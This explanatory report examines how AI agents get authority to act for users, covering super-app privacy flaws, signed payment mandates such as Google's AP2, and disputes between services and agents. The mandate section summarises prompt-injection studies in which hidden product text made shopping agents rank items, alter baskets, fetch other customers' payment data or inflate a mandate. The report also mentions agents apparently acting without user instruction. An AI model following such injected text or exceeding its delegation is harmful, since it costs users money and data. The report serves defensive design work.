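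In August 2026, a technical centre that supports China's internet regulator flagged 75 apps for personal-data violations, according to MLex's *DJI, StepFun apps among 75 flagged by China over personal-data violations* (2026). Of these, 26 had failed to disclose their privacy policies or key details of how they handled data. Most of the 26 were WeChat mini-programs, in fields including online health care and ride-hailing, which suggests that WeChat's review still lets through mini-programs that fall short of the legal minimum. A wider campaign in 2026 has reviewed more than 20,000 apps and software kits, according to MLex's *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign*.

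A declaration written before an agent starts its task would be even less informative. An enforcement point would work better if it checked each data transfer against the task rather than against a general statement of what the agent might collect.

### Approved code that changed afterwards

WeChat reviews mini-programs before release, so dishonest developers have an incentive to hide abusive behaviour until after the review. *Understanding Miniapp Malware* (Yang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) draws on about 4.6 million WeChat mini-programs collected over more than two years. WeChat had removed 360,467 of them by the end of 2022. The paper classes 19,905 of the removed mini-programs as malicious because their code also contained a way to evade review. These harvested personal data, inflated advertising income or spread services that WeChat prohibits.

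In one example, a mini-program checked a file on the developer's server each time it opened. Depending on a setting in that file, it displayed either a harmless list of foods with their nutritional values or a web page of the developer's choosing. The developer could leave the harmless setting on during the review and switch afterwards without changing the code that the reviewer had approved.

The malicious mini-programs made up only about 0.4% of the collection. That count excludes any that WeChat had not caught, and it may include a few that had suspicious code but were removed for another reason. WeChat did remove all of the mini-programs counted, which is evidence in its favour as a gatekeeper.

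In July 2022, WeChat banned a list of software libraries that let a mini-program run new code after approval. This made evasion harder, but developers can write their own equivalents, and a mini-program can switch between two pages without such a library. User reports are the fallback, but *Real or Rogue?* (2026) found malicious mini-programs that imitate the platform's own page for reporting abuse, so complaints may go to the people behind the mini-program instead of the platform.

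A developer had to build that switch deliberately, but an AI agent has something like it by default, so approval before release can't replace an enforcement point. Users should also be able to report a problem from a screen that neither the agent nor the service can draw.

### Shared cookies

WeChat gives each mini-program its own storage, but it also lets mini-programs open web pages in a web view, a small browser inside the app. *Demystifying Cookie Sharing Risks in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that WeChat, Alipay, TikTok and Baidu each kept the cookies (small pieces of data that websites leave in a browser) from all these web views in one shared store. If the hotel's mini-program and another one opened pages on the same web domain, the second could read data the first had left there, such as the patient's phone number, without asking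 the patient for it.

The researchers then analysed 351,483 WeChat mini-programs and identified 9,877 as vulnerable. These used one of seven domains where mini-programs both sent sensitive data to web pages and received it back. More than half, 5,952, used a single domain owned by Youzan, which supplies online shops. Youzan's pages were presumably receiving data from those shops already, so the total may overstate the additional exposure. The analysis shows only that data could leak this way. A deliberate theft would need two cooperating mini-programs and a user who opened both, though not necessarily at the same time.

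The flaws in WeChat and TikTok received CVE numbers, and those for Alipay and Baidu were pending at publication. The proposed remedy is to give each mini-program a separate web view and ask the user before any data passes between them. An agent that uses one browser session and one memory for the hospital, the airline and the hotel recreates the shared storage, so its designer has to decide whether the hotel's page should ever be open in the same session as the hospital appointment letter.

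### When the platform is the problem

Alipay's conduct in January 2018 calls into question the assumption, made in most of the research so far, that the platform is honest but careless. The company offered users a report on their spending over the past year. According to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba’s payments affiliate apologises for opting in users for credit scoring system*, the report's landing page had a pre-ticked box that gave consent to the service agreement of Zhima Credit, a credit-scoring business under the same parent, Ant Financial (now Ant Group).

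China's internet regulator found that the agreement let Alipay and Zhima share user information with third parties by default, contrary to data protection rules. It ordered both to correct their practices, as Yicai Global's *China Internet Watchdog Calls on Alibaba to Rectify Data Collection Practices* reports. Ant apologised and said the box "was erroneously 'checked' by default", in a statement quoted in CGTN's *Zhima Credit apologizes for its annual report's 'mistake'*. It also promised to review all its business lines, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Financial to Review Privacy Policy After Receiving Slap on Wrist* (2018).

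Privacy International's *Chinese regulator rebukes Ant Financial for automatic credit scoring enrollment* gives the number affected as 520 million. That was Ant's entire user base, but only people who opened the annual report would have seen the consent box for credit scoring. Even this smaller group matters for permission design, because no access control failed. The software had a record of consent, and the company that wrote the consent screen stood to gain if users agreed. The same conflict of interest arises when one company supplies an AI agent, words its approval screens and earns money from what the user approves.

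A platform can also learn a lot about its users without asking them for anything. *I Can Tell Your Secrets* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2025) studied two kinds of record that a super-app routinely collects: which mini-programs a person uses, and what they tap inside them. The researchers, some of whom worked at Ant, trained a model on data from 200 Alipay users and tested it on more than 219,000. It inferred private attributes with over 95.5% accuracy for about 16% of the users, a share that would be more than 200 million people across all of Alipay. The accuracy figure does not cover the other 84%.

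The attacker in this study was an employee in a department without access to sensitive data. Internal controls would not have stopped them, because the company had classed the usage records as harmless. Of the 31 super-app privacy policies the researchers read, only WeChat's mentioned collecting a history of the mini-programs a person used. After hearing about the results, four companies agreed to change their privacy statements, which tells users about the collection but does not reduce it.

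In *Analysis of Information Flows and Privacy in the WeChat Ecosystem*, Wang, Lin and Knockel (2023) intercepted WeChat's network requests and found that the app sent its most detailed activity tracking while a mini-program was running, and that every mini-program was enrolled in this tracking. An AI agent's activity log would be at least as revealing, since it could record a hospital visit, a hotel and a payment in a single file. An audit trail kept to help explain failures therefore needs its own access limits.

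*Don't Trust the Super-App* (Priyanka, Ortwein and colleagues, 2026) examines what a hostile platform could do by studying Max, a Russian super-app that the state has promoted while restricting its competitors. Max can capture a mini-program's screen, read and change its stored data, insert code while it runs, handle its network traffic, and control the tokens that tell a service who the user is. Controlling those tokens could let Max impersonate any user to any mini-program. The researchers demonstrated these capabilities but did not observe Max using them against people. The paper argues that the capabilities come with the architecture, so other super-apps have them too.

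A patch cannot remove powers that the platform needs to run mini-programs, so Priyanka and colleagues propose changes to the phone's operating system instead. Under their proposal, users could cut off a super-app's network access and background activity, someone could audit what passes between the super-app and a mini-program, and mini-programs could establish trust without relying on the super-app. Whoever builds an agent platform similarly has to work out who outside the platform would have a record if it acted in a patient's name without permission.

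### What perfect scopes would still allow

Better engineering would have prevented many of these failures. A complete check on location data would have closed the gaps on QQ and Alipay. Temporary codes would have kept master keys out of public code, and separate cookie stores would have isolated mini-programs from each other. All of this was possible with existing techniques, and in some cases a rival had already avoided the problem. When a user closed a mini-program, for example, QQ and ByteDance's apps deleted temporary files that WeChat left behind. Developers' login errors are harder to eliminate because they occur on thousands of separate servers, but platforms could test logins while the mini-program is running, as MiniAuth does, instead of searching the code for a forbidden name.

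These repairs would not prevent every abuse, even if a super-app made all of them. The hotel could still pass on a phone number that the patient had properly agreed to share. Two mini-programs with separate cookie stores could compare phone numbers on their own servers. Yang, Zhang and Lin point out that a malicious mini-program can avoid the permission system by persuading people to type in their details. The platform itself could also draw conclusions from usage records or tick the consent box.

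Some apps get excess access because the available scopes are too broad, and enforcing those scopes strictly doesn't help. Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* describes a comparable problem outside super-apps, in the add-on marketplaces for services such as Google Workspace. It reports that 677 apps asked for at least one permission beyond their stated function. Some had little choice, since Google offers no scope that lets an app edit a spreadsheet but not delete it. Narrower scopes would help in those cases, but somebody would have to foresee each distinction users might care about.

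With both the $500 gift card and the emailed appointment letter, the agent would be using permissions the patient had granted, and every scope check would pass.

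## Signed, limited delegation that any service can check

The $500 gift card purchase passes every scope check because a scope such as "make payments" doesn't specify a payee or an amount. A mandate replaces this general permission with signed limits on who may receive money, how much, and until when. The airline, the hotel and the patient's bank can each check the signature themselves, so they do not need a super-app between them.

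### From "make payments" to one payment

Scopes work well for a request like "read my profile", which means the same thing every time. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), an internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives a transfer of 45 euros to "Merchant A" as an example of something a scope cannot express. The standard adds a field to the OAuth request where the app lists the exact actions it is requesting.

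Each entry in the list has a type, such as "payment initiation", and the type determines which other details the entry can contain. For a bank transfer, these include the currency, the amount, and the payee's name and account number. The bank's authorization server uses these details to ask for the user's consent and then issues a token tied to those details. The server must reject any entry with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field, so an app cannot add a term that the bank doesn't understand.

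If the patient's bank supported this, the patient could approve a $310 payment to the airline instead of payments in general, and the resulting token could not be used to buy a gift card.

A single entry grants every combination of the values in it, so it can permit more than the patient intended. Suppose the agent asks, in one entry, to "read" and "send" the "appointment letter" and the "booking confirmation". The patient may have meant that the agent should read the letter and send the confirmation, but the entry also lets it send the letter. Two separate entries would avoid this.

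A harder problem is that each service defines its own types. For example, "write" access may include "read" at one service but not at another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore offer no standard way to tell whether one request is for more access than another. An agent dealing with an unfamiliar hotel also has no standard way to find out which details to send. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) proposes that services publish machine-readable descriptions of their types and be able to return the details they need when they refuse a request.

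Even with those fixes, the token mainly concerns the bank that issued it and the services that rely on that bank. It gives the hotel no general way to check what the patient authorised.

### Credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials that a service could check together. The first is a user ID token, which many websites already accept when someone logs in through another company's account. The second is an agent ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, in which the user authorises that agent to act for them within stated limits and for a set time. The delegation token refers to the other two, so a thief cannot attach the user's delegation to a different agent.

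With the three credentials, the hotel can see that an agent rather than the patient is making the booking, whose agent it is, and whether the delegation covers the booking. The proposal builds on OAuth and its login extension, OpenID Connect, so services could reuse much of what they already have.

Few people would write such limits by hand. South and colleagues suggest translating the user's instructions from ordinary language into structured permissions that software can enforce and people can inspect. If an AI model does the translation, this step is a weak point, because the signature will protect whatever the model wrote, including any mistakes.

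### Passing authority to sub-agents

The patient's agent might hand the hotel search to a second agent. In a delegation chain, each agent can pass on only some of the authority it received. If the patient allows $600 for travel, the patient's agent could let the hotel agent spend up to $270, on hotels only, with an earlier expiry. The hotel agent could then narrow the permission further but never widen it.

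One way to build this is the macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014. The issuing service uses a secret key *k* to compute a code *s*₀ = H(*k*, *m*), where *m* identifies the token and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction *c*₁, such as "hotels only", by computing *s*₁ = H(*s*₀, *c*₁) and passing on *s*₁ without *s*₀. The next holder can add *c*₂ in the same way but cannot remove *c*₁, because that would require *s*₀.

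Checking a macaroon requires the secret *k*, so macaroons suit a service that checks its own tokens. For a permission that any service can check, each link in the chain needs a public-key signature instead. The patient signs a limit together with the main agent's public key, the main agent signs a tighter limit together with the hotel agent's public key, and so on. The hotel verifies every signature and accepts a request only if the request satisfies every limit.

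Narrowing authority at each link in a delegation chain does not limit total spending. If the main agent gives $600 of authority to each of two sub-agents, neither has more than its parent, but together they can spend $1,200. The main agent has to divide the budget between them, or a shared service has to track their combined spending. A verifier also needs a common language for limits to tell whether one is narrower than another, but RFC 9396 leaves that language to each service.

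### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has two kinds of mandate, and each can be open or closed. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, now hosts work on the specification.

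AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes five roles, and one company may play several of them:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and drafts the mandates.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user a mandate and obtains their consent. It must not use a language model.
- The merchant provides the checkout and fulfils the order.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases a means of payment.
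- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.

A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. A closed mandate applies to one finished basket, while an open mandate sets limits for a basket that does not exist yet.

| Mandate | What it fixes | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Permitted merchants and items | Not needed | User | Merchant |
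| Open payment | Limits such as payees, amount and card | Not needed | User | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network |
| Closed checkout | One basket, as the merchant signed it | User | Agent | Merchant |
| Closed payment | One payee, amount and card | User | Agent | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network |

If the patient is present, the merchant first signs the finished checkout. The agent then drafts both closed mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the patient, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's checkout that changes if anyone alters the checkout. An attacker who steals the payment mandate therefore can't use it for a different checkout.

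AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this procedure, since the user approves the final basket either way. The protocol adds more when the user is away:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with limits and its own public key.
2. The trusted surface shows them to the patient, who approves them and leaves.
3. The agent later fills a basket, and the merchant signs the checkout.
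4. The agent drafts closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider checks both payment mandates, open and closed, and releases a payment token.
6. The merchant checks both checkout mandates and asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The agent reveals only the limits that a verifier needs. If the patient allowed three hotels, the one that gets the booking doesn't need to know about the other two.

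AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which the user allows one named shop to charge up to $200 for one pair of trainers. The open mandates granting this permission expire after an hour. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and signs a closed mandate for that amount, which the verifiers can confirm is within the limits the user set.

"User" in the table covers two models. In one, the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a payment credential on their phone. In the other, the company that supplies the agent shows the approval screen and signs with its own key. The second model is simpler, but every verifier has to trust every such company to ask for the user's approval properly. The company recording consent may gain from getting it, as with Alipay's pre-ticked consent box.

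The current AP2 specification binds an open mandate to an agent's key, but it doesn't cover how shops decide which agents to trust or how one shopping agent delegates to another. South and colleagues' proposal or a delegation chain would need these features.

### Card networks and the OpenAI–Stripe protocol

Visa and Mastercard began by identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an approved agent signs its web requests so that a shop can distinguish it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent its own card token in place of the customer's card number. A shop or bank can then recognise an agent's payment, but it can't tell from this whether the patient wanted a particular hotel. Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user authorised. *Signing the Transaction but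 Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classifies it as proof for settling disputes afterwards, not as a way to stop a bad purchase.

OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol thirteen days after AP2. It connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and to Stripe's payment token, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online analysis of AP2. Stripe limits that token to a particular seller, amount and period. For the patient's $240 hotel bill, the token gives much of the protection of a closed payment mandate with fewer parties involved. AP2's extra mechanisms are most useful when the bank, the shop and the agent's supplier have no payment company in common.

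### A mandate for the hospital trip

Suppose the appointment is on 3 December. The patient could sign one permission for a $600 trip, but a $500 gift card would fit under that total. AP2's standard item list also can't be split across several checkouts, and the airline and the hotel have one each. The patient therefore signs two pairs of open mandates:

| Term | Flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Payee type | Airline | Hotel |
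| Item | One return ticket | One room for two nights |
| Travel dates | Out 2 December, back 4 December | Nights of 2 and 3 December |
| Maximum payment | $330 | $270 |
| Number of payments | One | One |
| Means of payment | The patient's debit card | The patient's debit card |
| Holder | This agent's key only | This agent's key only |
| Signed | 20 November, 10:00 | 20 November, 10:00 |
| Expires | 20 November, 14:00 | 20 November, 14:00 |

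The two maximums add up to $600, and neither is large enough for the gift card.

AP2 has standard fields for the maximum, the card, the key and the expiry, but not for the payee type or the travel dates. Its payee limit is a list of named merchants. Its date limit controls when the payment happens, so it would not stop an agent from paying in November for a hotel room in March.

There are two ways round this. The agent could shortlist two airlines and three hotels before the patient signs, and list the codes those merchants use for suitable tickets and rooms. This works if each code stands for specific dates. Alternatively, someone could define new limits for payee type and travel date. AP2 permits this, but a verifier must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. It can then ask for the patient's direct approval, which is safe, but the delegation was meant to let the patient leave.

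Verifiers also have to read the numbers the same way. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, so $330 is 33000. But one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, and the example for a total budget appears to be in dollars. Reading cents as dollars could make a limit a hundred times too high.

With a shortlist and dated item codes, the verifiers should respond as follows:

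| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $310 for a listed ticket, at 10:20 | Accept | Merchant, item, amount and time all fit |
| $240 for a listed room, at 10:40 | Accept | Merchant, item, amount and time all fit |
| $500 gift card from an outside seller | Refuse | The seller is not listed and the price exceeds both maximums |
| $285 for a listed room | Refuse | The price exceeds $270 |
| $310 ticket for 12 March | Airline refuses | The ticket's code is not listed |
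| $240 for a listed room, at 15:00 | Refuse | The mandate has expired |
| $250 gift card from a listed hotel | Credential provider accepts, hotel should refuse | Only the hotel checks the item |
| Email the appointment letter to a stranger | No check | AP2 covers payments |

The $250 gift card shows a weakness in how AP2 divides the checking. The credential provider sees only the payee and the amount, and both are allowed. The hotel is responsible for checking the item, but a dishonest hotel has an incentive to skip that step. The signed checkout lists a gift card, so the patient would have useful evidence in a dispute, but the money would already be gone.

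The agent might also sign two closed mandates under the same open one and reserve two rooms. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a signed rejection receipt before it tries again, and to keep the language model from tampering with that receipt. AP2 says credential providers "may" reject overlapping mandates, so it is up to the provider whether anyone outside the agent blocks the second booking.

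### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

A signature on a mandate is good evidence that someone with the right key approved its contents, but no evidence that the agent chose them honestly. Hidden text on the hotel's page could influence the agent before it drafts anything, and every later signature would still be valid.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained hidden instructions to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials, compared with none of the control trials. In six of the ten, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. In a second test, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten trials. The study used one model and one shopping task, so its percentages are rough, but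 the difference in rankings between the first test and its controls is unlikely to be due to chance.

A signed mandate is also open to replay, in which someone reuses it or moves it into a different context. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) concluded that verifiers need both to tie a mandate to its context and to accept it only once, because each measure stops failures that the other misses. Version 0.2 added defences against replay, but Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond the Mandate* how an attacker might get around them. The attacker answers the agent's search for a merchant with a web address in which the digit 1 replaces the letter l. If the agent's software doesn't compare the address exactly, it connects to a service that supports only the old version.

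Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to attack, so they built their own test system. One attack on it turned a request for a $50 camera into a valid mandate for $80:

1. The agent had a sub-agent that was supposed to alert the user to any departure from the request. An update to its prompt had made it too willing to accept excuses.
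2. The merchant's catalogue claimed that a $50 purchase might need up to $80 of "headroom", with the payee to be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's price tool returned a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
4. The agent copied the range into the open payment mandate and left out the payee limit. The sub-agent raised no alert.
5. The user saw the wider terms, accepted the explanation and approved them.
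6. The merchant charged $80 for the same camera.

The attack needs a weakened check and a trusting user, so it does not show how often this would happen. But the patient's $270 hotel limit has the same weakness, because the agent drafts it. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee limit, and refuse any amount above the user's original request. Those checks have to run outside the language model and have access to that request.

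Louck and colleagues tested the sample software that Google publishes with version 0.2, using the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models. They put three kinds of text into product descriptions. The first told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods, and this worked in 90% of 50 trials. The second told it to change the basket, for example by adding an item, and worked in 56% of 50 trials. The third made a false claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued, but gave no instruction. The agent then recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording, up from 32% and 14% in the first round.

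False claims are particularly hard to handle because shops also have legitimate reasons to tell agents that products are out of stock. Such claims misled all 17 Google models in the study at least 23% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% of the time. They misled Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only about 1% of trials, and it often avoided the error by checking the claim or suggesting another option. Better models can therefore help considerably, but a hotel or bank that receives a mandate cannot choose which model the patient's agent uses.

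Google's designers accept much of the objection. In AP2, they assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treat every agent as a potential attacker. They say that limits in the mandate keep the worst financial result "strictly bounded", even if the agent chooses badly.

The evidence supports this reply where someone has set suitable limits. Louck and colleagues took corrupted purchases from tests of 27 models and ran them through AP2's own checks. With a list of permitted payees, the checks rejected all 634 attempts to redirect the money. With a maximum equal to the requested price, they rejected all 534 inflated prices. But all 597 baskets with an unwanted extra item passed the price check, because the total hadn't changed. A list of permitted items should catch those if the merchant applies it honestly.

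Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present had no such limits, although the one for absent users did. The user therefore had to notice a bad basket, and developers may be most likely to start with this kind of purchase. Looking up another customer's payment methods is a different problem, because it happens before any mandate exists. Google accepted that report as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer. When Louck and colleagues wrote their paper, the fix was still waiting on another issue, and Google was still reviewing the findings on false claims.

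The limits would greatly reduce how much a false claim about price or availability could cost the patient. If a hotel persuades the agent that cheaper rooms have sold out, it can raise the bill from $240 to $270, and the airline can add at most $20 to the fare. The patient could lose the full $600 if the bookings turn out to be useless, but not the rest of their savings.

Louck and colleagues propose a further check for this kind of steering. If the user has set no budget, the agent's software asks for confirmation before buying anything more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. The check flagged all 68 steered purchases in their test. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product when the user had stated no budget, but none of the eight when the user had stated one. They present a budget as a way to remove the unnecessary prompts without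 reducing protection. But as they describe the rule, a budget also counts as permission to spend up to it, so the patient who set a $270 limit would get no warning about the extra $30.

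## Services that decide for themselves which agents to admit

A valid mandate shows that the patient agreed to a purchase, but it doesn't oblige the hotel or the bank to deal with the patient's agent. A growing number of services hold that an agent needs their permission as well as the customer's. The account is on their computers, the customer accepted their terms when opening it, and they may bear part of the loss if an agent misuses it.

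### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills reported in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Axios, 22 October 2026) that major American banks were finding AI agents inside customers' accounts. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among those trying to contain the risk.

In general, agents had logged in with usernames and passwords that customers had given them. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so they treat this as unauthorised access even when the customer agreed to it. Executives worried most about agents that could make purchases or move money. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act without any instruction from the user.

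Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents from its platforms, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them, according to Mills's sources. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give their login details to anyone. Within a week, Bank of America had told its customers to stop sharing passwords with agents (Collins, 2026). Banks were also planning how to secure accounts and quickly restore customers' access in an emergency.

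Morgan Stanley denied part of this account, with a spokesperson saying the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The denial is compatible with the block, because a bank can shut out agents that customers sent without having seen one go rogue. But the claim that agents acted on their own still rests on unnamed sources, and Mills does not tie it to any particular bank.

The claim is also hard for a bank to check. Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions, and a bank can't rule out instructions it has no way to see. An agent told to get an overdraft fee refunded might sensibly contact the call centre, but the bank would see only an unexpected approach from a machine. Its record of the contact can be the same as if the agent had been hijacked.

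One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart or to know whether a customer authorised them. So a correct password might come from the customer, an agent the customer sent, or an intruder. Fraud systems typically look for signs such as an unfamiliar device or inhumanly fast typing, and an authorised agent can easily show both.

Most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it. This lets an agent see financial information but not act on it, as is already the case with budgeting apps such as Quicken. With read-only access, the patient's agent could confirm that the account holds the $550 for the trip, but it couldn't pay the airline. If it were hijacked, it couldn't buy the $500 gift card from that account either, although it could still copy the patient's transaction history. Read-only access addresses the banks' main fear, but it also removes most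 of what makes an agent more useful than a budgeting app.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Amazon has tested in court whether a service can enforce a refusal. In 2025, Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "subterfuge" and warned of security risks, citing a press report that Comet would open a link in an obvious phishing email and prompt its user for bank login details.

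Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies software to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first detected and blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

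The deciding question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine, where the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) reasoned that the law applies to people and companies, that the Assistant is only a tool, and that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's systems by using it. Amazon's reading of the law might also have exposed ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

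The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point. It left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and logs in from there would be a harder case. Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Under this ruling, a customer's permission is a good defense against a hacking claim, but it may not be a defense against a claim for breach of contract.

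Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

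A service can block an agent by technical means without a court order. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse from its store the evening before the new filing, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Customers saw a pop-up message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

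### The Doubao phone

Chinese apps had reached a similar position nine months earlier. On 1 December 2025, the phone maker ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan ($495) phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built in. Doubao could order takeaway food, book tickets, compare prices and reply to WeChat messages by voice command, according to China Daily (2025).

Doubao operated apps through the phone's screen, where the user was already logged in, rather than logging in to each service from outside. ZTE had given it system-level accessibility permissions without asking the apps' developers, as Singapore Management University's *Why ByteDance's AI phone hit a wall* explains. These permissions, which phone makers created mainly for people with disabilities, let one program read the screen and press buttons in another.

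Within two days, WeChat was logging users out when Doubao tried to run it, with a message about an abnormal "login environment". Two state-owned banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, showed pop-ups asking users to turn the assistant off, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and Alipay also restricted the phone. Tencent denied targeting Doubao, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). ByteDance reduced what the agent could do and suspended its use in some competitive games.

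The banks couldn't distinguish the agent's taps from the user's, according to Lawfare. American banks would describe the same difficulty in 2026. Lawfare also reports that critics called Doubao a "burglar". Its defenders saw the dispute as a fight over customers and data. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

### Double authorisation

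In China, the apps' position in this dispute is called double authorisation (双重授权). It holds that an agent operating an app needs consent from both the user and the app's developer. WeChat's own assistant follows the same principle, since it calls only mini-programs whose developers have opted in.

The idea has a precedent in a 2016 case over user data that Maimai, a professional networking app, had taken from the social network Sina Weibo. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that Maimai needed three consents: the user's consent for Weibo to share the data, Weibo's own consent, and the user's consent for Maimai to use it. In 2025, Chinese industry associations applied double authorisation to phone agents in voluntary standards. The judgment doesn't settle the Doubao dispute, because it concerned one company taking another's data, whereas Doubao pressed buttons at the user's request.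 The standards don't settle it either, since they bind only those who adopt them.

Double authorisation could let a service permit some actions by agents and not others. A hotel's app could let agents search for rooms and book them but let only a person change the payment card. The phone's operating system could then check both the user's setting and the hotel's before passing an agent's tap to the app. The hotel could limit what agents do in its app without having to choose between letting Doubao do everything and logging the customer out. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, expects coexistence to require trade-offs such as paid interfaces for agents and shared revenue. Webster (2026), in *Why AI Agents Will Live or Die on Permission*, similarly predicts that the agents that last will be those that services invite in.

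When each service decides for itself which agents to admit, one refusal can stop a whole errand. The patient's trip involves a hospital, an airline, a hotel and a bank. If each had an independent 80% chance of admitting the patient's agent, all four would admit it only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The patient might then finish the job by hand, or switch to an agent that hides what it is.

### The case for letting customers choose

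People have long sent others to deal with businesses for them, and a business doesn't usually get to approve who they send. Perplexity made this argument when Amazon sued it, saying that Amazon did not believe in "your right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive. For a patient who is ill or cannot see well, an agent may be the only practical way to use a hospital's website. A service that can refuse any software acting for a customer could also refuse a screen reader, which relies on much the same permissions that ZTE gave Doubao.

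The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The court agreed that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

Services that refuse agents also tend to have money at stake. Agents do not look at advertisements, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Amazon's real concern may be the tens of billions of dollars it could lose in advertising. Amazon and Tencent also compete with the agents they decide whether to admit. Amazon's experimental agent, Buy for Me, buys from other retailers within Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Tencent began testing an assistant inside WeChat six months after WeChat logged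 out Doubao's users.

Services can reasonably object to the comparison with a secretary, who works for one employer, because hidden text on one popular page could hijack thousands of agents within an hour. A bank can detect a pattern across its customers' accounts that no single customer could see. It also has good reason to act before it understands the cause, since money that has left an account may be hard to recover.

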